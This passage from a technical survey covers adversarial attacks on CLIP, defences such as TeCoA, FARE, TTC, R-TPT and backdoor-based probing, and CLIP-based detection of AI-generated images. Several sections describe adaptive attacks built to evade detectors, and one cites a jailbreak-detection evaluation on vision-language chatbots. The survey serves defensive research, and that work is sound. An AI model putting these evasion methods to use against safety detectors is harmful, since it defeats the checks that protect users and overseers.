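where $L$ is the victim's classification error and $\beta$ sets how much weight evasion gets. Both terms have usable gradients. The attacker does not have the defender's 200 images but could estimate the averages and weights from similar ones. Success is not certain, since one perturbation has to satisfy two models, but Fort reversed the ranking of a comparable CLIP-based score with changes of only 1/255.

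The 70-text detector was tested against attacks that took it into account, and its average AUROC fell to 79.3% on one dataset and 83.8% on another, compared with 97% to 99.9% for the same attack types in the ordinary test. Four distance measures like those GeoDetect uses did worse, at 65% to 75%, although Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that GeoDetect holds up under adaptive attacks. The 70-text detector's designers made this comparison, and they describe the attacks only in general terms. A better attack could lower all of these figures.

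MirrorCheck is harder to attack because captions are made of separate words, which interrupt the gradient between the original image and the generated one. To bypass the words, Fares and colleagues trained a small network to translate the captioning model's internal features directly into the features that guide the image generator. Their attacker uses this network to calculate gradients, averages over the detector's random choices, and knows every model in the pool. The attack runs for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Detection accuracy under this attack is above 98% with seven or more encoders.

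The test used only ten pairs of an image and a target caption. Even if MirrorCheck caught all ten, the true evasion rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. A more serious problem is that the adaptive attack is easier to detect than the ordinary one. With ten encoders, MirrorCheck's accuracy against the ordinary transfer attack on the same captioning model is about 92%. An attacker who knows about the detector can always use the ordinary attack, so a properly working adaptive attack should evade detection at least as often. MirrorCheck's higher accuracy against the adaptive attack suggests that the optimisation failed, perhaps because the translating network gave poor gradients.

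Fares and colleagues also tried a second adaptive attack with a different objective, which was more successful. The detector used one to five CLIP encoders, and the attacker knew all of them, all but one, or all but two.

| Encoders in the detector | Attacker knows all | All but one | All but two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | – |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
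| 5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

These figures are for the version with random noise in the encoders' weights. Without the noise, accuracy against an attacker who knows every encoder is between 0.55 and 0.75. With one encoder, detection is no better than chance, although Fares and colleagues describe detection in this case as still high. All the values are multiples of 0.05, which suggests about 20 images per test, so small differences between them mean little. Using more encoders seems to help, as does keeping some of them secret, but the number of public CLIP models is limited, and an attacker can include them all. The attack was also less effective than the ordinary one, producing captions less similar to the attacker's target.

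### Outside tests

Nobody outside the original team appears to have re-tested A4D. MirrorCheck has one independent test, on the different problem of detecting jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran it on five jailbreaks. Its average AUROC was 0.55 on LLaVA, 0.49 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.58 on CogVLM. For one attack that perturbs the image, it was 0.93 on LLaVA but 0.36 on Qwen2.5-VL. These results show that MirrorCheck does not reliably detect all kinds of manipulated input. They don't contradict Fares and colleagues' results, because a chatbot's answer to a harmful question need not describe the picture, and a picture generated from that answer may differ from the original with or without an attack.

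*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls* reports that researchers have often not tested several detectors, including MirrorCheck, against the latest attacks on captioning models and chatbots. It cites success rates near 100% for such attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its experiments, a simple detector trained to recognise the traces of an older attack in a chatbot's internal features missed nearly all images from newer attacks on one dataset. MirrorCheck might do better because it does not learn the traces of particular attacks, but newer attacks that are also optimised on several CLIP models at once could defeat the comparison it depends on.

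## Robustness of CLIP itself to adversarial images

An attacker who can shift CLIP's embeddings can interfere with any detector or classifier that uses them. Researchers have mostly studied attacks on CLIP as a classifier, by perturbing test images and counting how many it still labels correctly.

### Natural changes and deliberate ones

CLIP is known for its robustness to natural changes, such as blur or a drawing in place of a photograph. Experiments in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) show that little of this robustness carries over to deliberate changes. The ViT-B/32 model labels 62.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly. It scores 55.0% on newly collected photographs of the same classes, 65.4% on artworks and other renditions, 39.8% on sketches, and 30.4% on photographs that researchers selected because they are hard to classify. After an attacker who has the model's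 weights changes each colour value by at most 4/255, the model scores 0.0% on all five sets.

Natural changes to an image don't depend on the model, whereas an attacker searches for the change that harms the model most. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports that random noise of up to 4/255 barely affected CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets, which was 61.6% with the noise and 61.5% without it. A computed perturbation of at most 1/255 lowered it to 2.7%.

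A zero-shot classifier is adversarially robust on an image if no perturbation within the budget changes its correct answer. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$, and with $\hat y(x)$ as the class whose text best matches image $x$, robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\bigl\{\,i:\ \hat y(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every }\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\,\bigr\}.$$

Researchers can't test every perturbation, so they run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The resulting figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might cause more errors. True robust accuracy also can't exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. If a defended model scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones, a stronger attack was available.

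### How far accuracy falls

*Backdoor as Probe* (September 2026) attacked CLIP ViT-L/14 with ten-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 0.6% on ImageNet and from 93.4% to 1.1% on CIFAR-10.

A larger model offers no real protection. The same attack lowers average accuracy over 16 datasets from 60.5% to 3.3% for ViT-B/32, from 63.6% to 1.0% for ViT-B/16, and from 68.9% to 1.7% for ViT-L/14.

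The attacker doesn't need to know the user's class list either. One attack in *Backdoor as Probe* used no labels or texts and pushed each image's embedding away from its original position. With a budget of 4/255, it reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1%. In *R-TPT*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) computed attacks with one prompt template and tested them on a model that used another, and CLIP still failed. Keeping the texts private therefore does little to protect a model whose image encoder is public.

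### Misleading text and perturbations that carry over

In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI put a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP learned from captioned pictures in which writing often names what the picture shows, so visible text strongly influences how it classifies an image.

Such a label exceeds the usual perturbation budget because it completely replaces the pixels it covers, while a budget of 4/255 allows only a faint change to each pixel. The defences described below are designed for faint changes spread over the whole image, so their results provide little evidence about protection against written labels.

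A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that causes errors on many different images. An attacker could compute it once and reuse it on new pictures without further optimisation. Attacks on different images have a common direction in CLIP's activations. To build its defence, *Backdoor as Probe* measured how an attack shifts these activations and averaged the shift over 1,000 ImageNet images. A detector tuned to this average direction also separated clean from attacked images on other datasets. Krakover and colleagues' measurements of attacks on other classifiers fit this pattern. A common direction makes universal perturbations plausible, but it doesn't show how often a single pixel pattern would succeed.

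Perturbations computed on one model can also work on others. Inkawhich and colleagues' attack, computed on two CLIP models, made an OOD detector built on other CLIP models reject nearly all ordinary pet photographs. Switching to a different public version of CLIP therefore may not stop an attack computed on the old one.

### Adversarial fine-tuning: TeCoA and FARE

One way to make CLIP more robust is to fine-tune it on adversarial images. Each training step computes perturbations against the current model, then updates the image encoder to reduce their effect. The text encoder stays frozen. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) describes the training objectives of the two best-known versions of this method.

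TeCoA, from 2023, uses labelled images. Let $\phi$ be the image encoder, $v_k$ the text embedding of class $k$, and $f_k(x)=\cos(\phi(x),v_k)$. For an image $x$ of class $y$, TeCoA minimises

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x+\delta)}}.$$

The maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the perturbation that makes the correct class least probable. Training then raises the probability of the correct class on that perturbed image. The objective does not specify where the encoder should place an image relative to texts outside the training classes, so the encoder may lose some of what CLIP had learned about them.

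FARE, from 2024, uses no labels. It compares the perturbed image's embedding with the one that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ gave the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2.$$

Suppose training brings this distance down to at most $r$ for some image. For any text embedding $v$ of length 1,

$$|v\cdot\phi(x+\delta)-v\cdot\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)|\le r,$$

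so the image matches every possible text nearly as it did before, whether or not the text appeared in training. This is why a FARE encoder can replace the original one without any change to the text encoder. The inequality is no guarantee for new images, though, because training lowers the loss only on the training images and only for the perturbations that its own attack finds.

TeCoA and FARE both make CLIP less accurate on clean images. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, and tested it on 16 other datasets. TeCoA raised accuracy under attack from 2.7% to 26.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 61.5% to 40.3%. On Food-101, its clean accuracy fell from 83.9% to 30.0%. FARE was more accurate than TeCoA on clean images, at 51.0%, but less accurate under attack, at 20.0%. PMG-AFT, which extends TeCoA with terms that keep the model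 close to the original CLIP, reached 42.3% on clean images and 28.8% under attack.

Part of the loss comes from training on a narrow dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean TinyImageNet images also lowered the average on the other datasets, to 55.8%. This drop is about a quarter of TeCoA's, and a broader training set might avoid some of it. Larger perturbations are harder to withstand. With a budget of 4/255 in both training and testing, TeCoA reached 35.6% on clean images and 10.0% under attack, while FARE reached 46.2% and 3.7%.

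The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy doesn't appear on every task. Croce and colleagues tested whether CLIP's embeddings can tell which of two pictures people find more similar to a third. On the NIGHTS dataset, a convolutional CLIP model agreed with people 87.2% of the time, rising to 90.6% after fine-tuning with FARE and 92.3% with TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, the original model scored 0.0%, the FARE model 74.3% and the TeCoA model 81.9%. The same fine-tuning still reduced clean accuracy on ordinary classification.

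### Counterattacks and "false stability"

Test-time defences avoid retraining. They leave CLIP as it is, or nearly so, and alter the incoming image or the texts before classifying.

The counterattack method in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, called TTC, starts from an observation about random noise. Let $f$ be the image encoder and $n$ a random noise pattern. The relative shift of the embedding is

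$$\rho(x)=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

This shift is unusually small for attacked images when the noise is small. The researchers call this "false stability" and picture the attacked image as trapped in a region of wrong answers that small noise can't move it out of. The shift grows disproportionately with larger noise.

Their mathematical explanation is less convincing than the measurement. They argue that an attack moves the image to a point where the embedding responds strongly in one particular direction, and that random noise has almost no component along that direction. But if $J$ is the matrix of the embedding's derivatives and each noise value has variance $\sigma^2$, then for small noise the expected squared shift is

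$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jn\|^2=\sigma^2\,\|J\|_F^2,$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $J$. A stronger response in one direction adds to this sum. On its own, it would make an attacked image more sensitive to noise, so something else must be reducing the response. The shift is also divided by the embedding's length, so an attack that lengthens the embedding would lower the ratio too.

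TTC uses false stability to decide when to act. It adds random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and computes how far the embedding shifts. If the shift is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and classifies it with the noise still on it. Otherwise it takes a few gradient steps to push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, again changing the image by at most 4/255. The defender doesn't know the correct class, but moving the embedding away from a wrong one often restores the correct classification. On the 16 datasets, accuracy under attack rose from 2.7% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. Random noise alone reached 3.9% under attack, so nearly all of the gain comes from the gradient steps.

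Stronger attacks undo most of this. With a budget of 4/255, TTC's accuracy under attack was 20.6%, and its clean accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 59.7% to 34.0% because the defence needed more steps. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* reports that TTC's accuracy on ten datasets is 6.8% when the attacker takes 100 steps instead of ten. *Backdoor as Probe* reports accuracy of 0.6% or less in each of four groups of datasets under AutoAttack at the same budget. None of these attacks was adapted to TTC.

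*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* introduces a successor to TTC, MAC, which counterattacks both the original image and an altered copy, then averages the two predictions. It sets the strength of each counterattack by how much the embedding moves when the defender slightly rotates, blurs or recolours the image. Strongly attacked images are less stable than clean ones under these changes, whereas TTC found attacked images more stable under small noise. The two results are compatible because moving and recolouring an image disturbs a perturbation in ways that faint noise does not, so the relative stability of attacked images depends on the kind of disturbance. MAC reaches 45.2% accuracy under the 100-step attack and 58.7% on clean images, where plain CLIP reaches 58.9%.

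### Test-time prompt tuning

R-TPT, the method of Sheng and colleagues, adjusts the texts. For each incoming image it makes a batch of altered copies, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and tunes the words around the class names to make CLIP more confident still. Earlier prompt tuning minimised the entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty, of the average prediction $\bar p$ over the $B$ selected copies. Sheng and colleagues split this quantity in two:

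$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Bigl[H(p^b)+\mathrm{KL}(p^b\,\|\,\bar p)\Bigr],$$

where $p^b$ is the prediction for copy $b$ and KL measures how far it departs from the average. Minimising the second term forces the copies to agree. This does little harm on clean images, but on an attacked image CLIP is often very confident in the wrong class, and the average drags the other copies towards it. R-TPT drops the second term and minimises only the first.

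It then combines the predictions for all the copies, weighting each copy by how similar its embedding is to those of its nearest neighbours. The attacked original usually lies far from the altered copies, so its weight is close to zero.

Prompt tuning provides little of the method's protection. In Sheng and colleagues' tests with a ResNet50 version of CLIP, tuning alone raised average accuracy under attack from 2.4% to 3.6%. Averaging the predictions over the cropped and altered copies of an image, with no tuning, raised it to 41.3%, and the complete method reached 45.8%. Most of the defence comes from cropping and altering the image, which weakens the perturbation. Tuning mainly repairs the loss of clean accuracy that averaging causes.

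With ViT-B/16 and an attack budget of 4/255, Sheng and colleagues report that R-TPT averages 41.2% accuracy under attack and 61.1% on clean images across eight datasets. The 41.2% is probably somewhat too high. On one of the datasets, Aircraft, the accuracy under attack equals the clean accuracy for every method they compare, including undefended CLIP. That looks like a copying error, since *Backdoor as Probe* reports 0.0% for undefended CLIP on Aircraft under a weaker attack. The true average must lie between 38.3%, if R-TPT got every attacked Aircraft image wrong, and 41.2%. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) reports 45.7% for a later method of the same kind that uses CLIP's attention to find parts of the image that the attack left intact.

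### A backdoor used as a probe

*Backdoor as Probe* (BaP) plants a backdoor in CLIP to help the defender. A backdoor normally makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. In BaP, the shift that attacks cause inside the model triggers the backdoor, which produces a signal the defender can read.

The defender first takes the average shift described earlier and keeps the part that lies in directions that clean images hardly use. Call the result $t$. The defender also picks an output direction $y$, derived from an arbitrary text such as "a white teapot", and changes one weight matrix $W$ in the image encoder to

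$$W'=W+\frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|^2}.$$

For an internal activation $h$, the edit adds $y\,(t\cdot h)/\|t\|^2$ to the layer's output. This addition is close to zero for a clean image, whose activation has little component along $t$, and large for an attacked image. The edit takes a few milliseconds and requires no training, but the defender needs attacked images to compute the average shift. The choice of text hardly matters, since replacing the teapot with a red sports car gave the same average accuracy.

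BaP flags an image when the signal exceeds a fixed threshold that 5% of the clean ImageNet images used for calibration exceed. It then repairs the flagged image with two gradient steps away from its current embedding and one step towards the region where clean images lie. Most of the repair's benefit comes from the two steps away, which maximise the same distance as TTC's counterattack. Without them, average accuracy under attack is 22.3% instead of 52.3%. The probe mainly improves the choice of which images to counterattack. This also saves time, since BaP spends about 4 milliseconds on an unflagged image, compared with 176 for R-TPT.

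Under AutoAttack at 4/255, BaP loses its lead over R-TPT on fine-grained datasets such as pets and flowers, scoring 17.4% to R-TPT's 42.8%, but keeps it on general objects, with 35.3% to 28.4%. BaP also does little to protect chatbots that use CLIP to process images. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16/255, BaP raised LLaVA's caption accuracy score, which is 100 for clean images, from 21.1 to 24.6 against one attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 against another.

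### Clean and robust accuracy compared

Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under a PGD attack. The columns differ in dataset, CLIP model or attack, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Defence | *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*: 16 datasets, 1/255 | *Backdoor as Probe*: 16 datasets, 1/255 | *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*: 10 datasets, 4/255 | Did these attacks take the defence into account? |
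|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% / 2.7% | 63.6% / 1.0% | 58.9% / 0.0% | – |
| TeCoA | 40.3% / 26.5% | – | – | Yes |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3% / 28.8% | – | – | Yes |
| FARE | 51.0% / 20.0% | – | – | Yes |
| TTC | 59.8% / 39.2% | 55.0% / 24.5% | 56.6% / 6.8% | No |
| R-TPT | – | 63.3% / 51.2% | 59.3% / 37.5% | No |
| BaP | – | 61.1% / 52.3% | – | Only in part |
| MAC | – | – | 58.7% / 45.2% | No |

Test-time defences seem to beat fine-tuning on both counts, but the comparison is unfair because the attacks differed, as the last column shows. A fine-tuned model's defence is entirely in its weights, so an attacker who computes perturbations on those weights also attacks the defence. For TTC, R-TPT and MAC, the attacker targeted CLIP alone and did not account for the defence applied afterwards. For BaP, the attacker used the edited weights but did not account for the detection and repair.

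Two of BaP's results confirm that the attacks in its evaluation were not the strongest possible, because leaving the images unchanged would have produced lower accuracy. On Aircraft it scores 22.4% on attacked images and 20.7% on clean ones, and on PCAM, a set of tissue images, it scores 52.8% and 48.6%. *ATAC* (2025) reports that its defence restores accuracy to a level comparable with, or above, that of CLIP on clean images, even under strong attacks. Unless the defence also makes CLIP more accurate on clean images, accuracy above that level means that these attacks were not the strongest possible either.

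### Attackers who know the defence

Several designers justify the weaker test. Sheng and colleagues argue that real attackers work from open-source models and don't know what the victim adds to them. *FPT-Noise* (2025) states the same assumption.

Accuracy falls sharply when the attack does account for the defence. The MAC paper tests an attack that computes gradients through the whole of MAC, using approximations where a step has no usable gradient, and accuracy drops from 45.2% to 17.5%. The paper stresses that this is still far better than TTC, which scores 2.4% on the same attack. R-TPT scores 36.2%, but this doesn't show that R-TPT is more secure, because the attack was aimed at MAC.

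The BaP paper tested an attacker who tries to fool the classifier and keep the probe's signal low at the same time. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 27.2%. The result depends on how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the signal low. With too little weight the probe detects the image, and with too much the image no longer fools the classifier. A real attacker could try several weights on each image and keep whichever worked, which can only lower the 27.2%. The attack also left out the repair step, so it could not search for perturbations that survive repair.

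TTC's designers describe an attack that includes one step of the counterattack in its calculation, but they give no results for it. R-TPT poses a different difficulty for attackers because it alters its copies at random. Attackers usually deal with this by averaging the gradient over several random draws. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), going from one draw to four lowered R-TPT's accuracy from 15.7% to 12.8% in one test and from 51.3% to 45.8% in another, with a budget of only 1/255. Four draws are few, and more might lower the accuracy further.

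*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports a more favourable outcome. Its defence scores each image for the directional bias that attacks leave, and it still detected about 81% of the images from an attack designed to evade it. Those images also fooled plain CLIP less often than ordinary attacked images do. This may mean that it is hard to evade the defence and still fool CLIP, or that the attack was poorly tuned. The designers of these defences or of competing ones ran all these adaptive tests, and such tests nearly always proved too weak in the cases that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined.

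### Would a robust CLIP make a worse detector?

Some detectors rely on CLIP's sensitivity to adversarial perturbations. A4D compares an image with descriptions of noise and tampering, which works only if the perturbation changes CLIP's embedding in a detectable way. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the encoder to be less sensitive to such perturbations, so it may also remove the change that A4D detects.

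*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* provides the closest evidence. When the researchers added random noise to clean images, the embeddings of adversarially fine-tuned encoders moved orders of magnitude less than those of the original CLIP. TTC treats any image whose embedding moves too little as attacked, so with a fine-tuned encoder it would presumably flag almost every image. The researchers avoided this by using the original encoder for the stability check and the fine-tuned one for the rest. Even then, the counterattack added only 2.5 points to TeCoA's accuracy under attack and 2.1 to PMG-AFT's. It added 13.9 points to the accuracy of FARE, whose encoder stays more sensitive.

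Croce and colleagues hypothesise that such changes occur because adversarial training suppresses features that are meaningless to people and strengthens those tied to the image's content. The suppressed features would include the texture of a perturbation.

Whether A4D would fail on a fine-tuned encoder has to be inferred from its formula. A4D standardises each similarity by its variation among clean images, so an encoder that responded less to everything would not weaken the signal. The signal weakens only if the shift caused by an attack shrinks more than the natural differences between clean images. FARE's objective encourages this, because it keeps each perturbed image close to its original position while keeping the clean images as far apart as they were. A4D might still detect perturbations larger than those used in training. Croce and colleagues trained with 4/255, and most of the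 attacks on which A4D was tested used 8/255.

If no perturbation within the budget can move an embedding by more than $r$, then a linear score with weights $w$ changes by at most about $\|w\|\,r$. This limits the evidence that an attack leaves, but it also limits how far an attacker can lower the score to avoid detection. MirrorCheck should benefit without this tradeoff, since it relies on CLIP's embedding to identify what an attacked picture actually contains.

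A developer could also run both encoders, using the original to detect tampering and a fine-tuned, more robust one to classify, much as in the TTC work. An attacker would then have to fool the robust encoder without causing detectable changes in the more fragile original's output. Since both sets of weights may be public, the setup would need testing against an attacker who optimises against both encoders at once.

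## AI-generated images: detection from CLIP features

A detector of generated images has to respond to how an image was made and ignore what it shows. A generated picture of a dog differs from a photograph only in its origin, so an OOD detector with "dog" among its known classes should accept it, and a defect detector will find no damage. Small classifiers trained on CLIP's frozen features work better than most detectors on images from generators that were absent from their training data. This seems surprising, because training on captions taught CLIP mainly to recognise content.

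### Why use an encoder that never learned the task

Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a whole network to distinguish photographs from generated images. They used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with 360,000 photographs and as many images from ProGAN, an early generator. *CLIP-Flow* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a classifier of this kind recognises images from ProGAN and generators with a similar structure, but can fail badly on images from diffusion models, which work differently, because it has learned ProGAN's particular traces. An image from another generator may lack those traces, and the network then classes it as a photograph.

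As a remedy, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) used the same training images but trained only a linear layer on frozen 768-dimensional embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14. CLIP had never been trained to tell real images from generated ones, so its features had not specialised in any one generator's traces. The linear layer, with 769 learned parameters, also has little capacity to specialise.

*Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2023) compared the ResNet-50 and CLIP-based detectors on images from 18 generators. The ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 0.646 and the CLIP-based detector 0.841. On Stable Diffusion, they scored 0.415 and 0.895. Both detectors were trained on the same data, so the gain comes from the network. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the CLIP network, because the two networks also differ in size, architecture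 and pre-training. The CLIP-based detector scored only 0.364 on images from DALL-E 3, meaning it usually ranked them as more genuine than real photographs.

### A few matched pairs instead of 720,000 images

Cozzolino and colleagues then built a detector that needs far less data. They gave captions of COCO photographs to the text-to-image model Latent Diffusion to produce pairs of real and generated images of the same subject. They passed both images through CLIP ViT-L/14 and used the output of its next-to-last layer to train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible margin. Matching the subjects prevents the classifier from associating a particular subject, such as bedrooms, with fake images.

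With only ten pairs, the AUROC was above 0.85 for research generators, both GANs (which include ProGAN) and diffusion models, but clearly lower for commercial tools. The table shows results with 10,000 pairs. For the last row, the training images also included compressed and resized copies. Corvi and colleagues' detector is a convolutional network trained on images from Latent Diffusion.

| Detector | Training images | Average AUROC, 18 generators | Same, after cropping, resizing and compression | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney v5 |
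|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (ResNet-50) | 720,000 | 0.646 | 0.615 | 0.109 | 0.402 |
| Corvi and colleagues (ResNet-50) | 360,000 | 0.842 | 0.708 | 0.608 | 1.000 |
| Ojha and colleagues (CLIP) | 720,000 | 0.841 | 0.718 | 0.364 | 0.662 |
| Cozzolino and colleagues (CLIP) | 20,000 | 0.898 | 0.781 | 0.776 | 0.753 |
| The same, with altered copies | 20,000 | 0.900 | 0.852 | 0.929 | 0.817 |

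The choice of training images matters about as much as the encoder, since the convolutional detector trained on Latent Diffusion images does as well on average as Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based one. Cozzolino and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the training data. When they replaced COCO with LSUN, which covers only a few kinds of scene, and Latent Diffusion images with ProGAN images, the AUROC on images from commercial tools fell from 0.805 to 0.447. Frozen features can evidently still carry traces of one generator, and a linear classifier can detect them.

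A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at a fixed threshold. On images from commercial tools, the version trained without altered copies had an AUROC of 0.805 but an accuracy of 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It usually scored generated images higher than photographs, but the score that best separated them had shifted away from the fixed threshold of 0.5. A user who doesn't know which generator to expect has no sample images for choosing a new threshold. Adding altered copies to the training set raised the accuracy to 67.3%.

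### Training without any generated images

CLIP-Flow takes its method from anomaly detection and uses no generated images in training. Yuan and colleagues first tried to model photographs alone and flag whatever did not fit, but this worked poorly, possibly because photographs are so varied. They therefore made stand-ins for generated images by damaging photographs. They convert a photograph $x$ into its spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform $\mathcal F$, delete a random part of them with a mask $m$, and convert the rest back:

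$$x'=\mathcal F^{-1}\bigl(m\odot \mathcal F(x)\bigr)$$

Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Generated images often have unusual patterns in some frequency bands, so a photograph with missing frequencies may resemble a generated image in this respect.

The detector computes CLIP features for both kinds of image, shortens them to a vector $z$, and estimates the probability density $p(z)$ with a normalizing flow. This is a network that maps $z$ reversibly to a vector $u$ with a simple bell-shaped distribution $p_U$, so that

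$$\log p(z)=\log p_U(u)+\log|\det J|,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the mapping. Training raises $\log p$ for photographs and lowers it for the damaged copies. An image with a low density then counts as generated.

On a benchmark that includes ProGAN, Glide and DALL-E, CLIP-Flow reached an accuracy of 87.3% and a mean average precision of 95.6%. Accuracy was still 84.9% when training used only photographs damaged by deleting frequencies, and so only lowered their density. That objective has no minimum, because a density can always be made smaller, so the result presumably depends on when training stops. The 84.9% accuracy suggests that deleting frequencies shifts CLIP's features in much the same direction as generating an image does.

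### Separation before any classifier is trained

*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, August 2026) reported that the CLIP embeddings of human and generated paintings partly separate without any training. Asperti analyzed a mixed collection with principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which the data vary most. The two groups formed largely distinct clouds when plotted on the first two directions. The generated paintings came from 19 generators, and the separation persisted with newer ones such as Midjourney 7 and Flux.2.

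The separation remained after conversion to greyscale and a reduction to 112 × 112 pixels, but largely disappeared at 24 × 24. Asperti also trained a classifier on the embeddings of random crops. When a crop's side was 10% of the picture's shorter side, accuracy was 51.6%, about chance. It rose to 76.3% at 20% and 94.3% at 40%. The relevant information therefore seems to lie in patterns larger than a brushstroke but smaller than the composition.

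Some of this separation may not come from the difference between human and machine. The human paintings in the main comparison are museum reproductions with less contrast than the generated pictures, and principal component analysis brings out whatever differs most between two collections, including how the images were photographed or scanned. Asperti concluded that file format and compression don't explain the separation, because saving each image again as a PNG file left the embedding unchanged. But PNG is lossless, so the test also left the pixels unchanged, along with any traces of earlier compression or scanning. The greyscale and low-resolution results are better evidence against such artefacts, although a difference in contrast would remain in both. The study did not cover photographs, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to them.

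### What the features respond to

Many detectors look for regular patterns that a generator leaves when it enlarges an image internally, which appear as sharp peaks in the image's frequency spectrum. Cozzolino and colleagues tested whether a CLIP-based detector needs these patterns by shrinking generated images to a quarter of their size, which removed them. The AUROC of Corvi and colleagues' convolutional detector fell from 1.000 to between 0.416 and 0.462 on three versions of Stable Diffusion. The CLIP-based detector trained with altered copies did not get worse. Its AUROC was 0.901 to 0.940 before the images were shrunk and 0.916 to 0.959 after.

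They also did the reverse, passing real photographs through the part of Stable Diffusion XL that compresses and reconstructs images. The photographs looked the same afterwards but carried the generator's peaks. The convolutional detector's AUROC fell to between 0.676 and 0.804, while the CLIP-based one stayed between 0.840 and 0.941. Someone could treat a genuine photograph this way to discredit it.

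Cozzolino and colleagues conclude that CLIP relies on higher-level, semantic features, but their experiments show only that it doesn't depend on the finest detail. In *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) narrowed down which frequencies matter by removing high ones step by step. A CLIP-based detector performed best with frequencies up to 0.2 of the sampling rate, whereas a comparable convolutional detector needed those up to 0.3. Together with Asperti's experiments on crops, this suggests that the CLIP-based detector uses medium-sized statistical patterns and doesn't need to notice errors such as a wrong shadow or a sixth finger.

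Nobody has fully identified those patterns. Asperti tried to predict an image's position on the two main directions from conventional image statistics. Colour and average brightness explained little. Wavelet statistics, which measure contrast at several scales and orientations, worked best and explained about 60% of the variation.

The two kinds of detector can complement each other because they use different evidence. Cozzolino and colleagues combined their detector with the one from Corvi and colleagues, and classified an image as real only when both detectors did. Average accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.5%.

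### Failures without an attacker

Ojha and colleagues' published detector does much worse on D3, a dataset of real images from the web and counterparts generated by four text-to-image models. Each generated image has the same file format and compression strength as its real counterpart, so detectors can't use differences in either as an easy clue. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured an AUROC of 0.68 for the published version and 0.95 after they retrained its linear layer on D3.

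CLIP's features therefore already contained the useful information, but the original classifier, trained on ProGAN, had learned the wrong direction in them. Retraining raised the scores of two convolutional detectors even higher, to 0.99. CLIP's advantage is in detecting images from unfamiliar generators, and it may disappear when the developer has plenty of training images from the generators the detector will face.

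Performance also varies between collections. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, retrained Ojha and colleagues' detector on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its AUROC was 0.992 on images from GPT-4o, a much newer generator, but 0.792 on Chameleon, a set of generated images that people had mistaken for real ones. The GPT-4o result may overstate the detector's performance, because that set has no matching photographs, so the researchers took the real images from another collection. Averaged over three collections, the detector caught 66% of generated images at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real ones.

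### White-box attacks and transfer between families

Small perturbations easily shift CLIP's embeddings, and someone can exploit this to pass off a generated picture as a photograph. Asperti's experiments show such shifts along the directions that separate human from generated paintings. Changes of less than 5% of the brightness range moved four images by 0.21 to 0.47 in the plot of these directions. Their starting positions along the main direction ranged from −0.45 to 0.03. The average movement in a later test was smaller, at 0.08.

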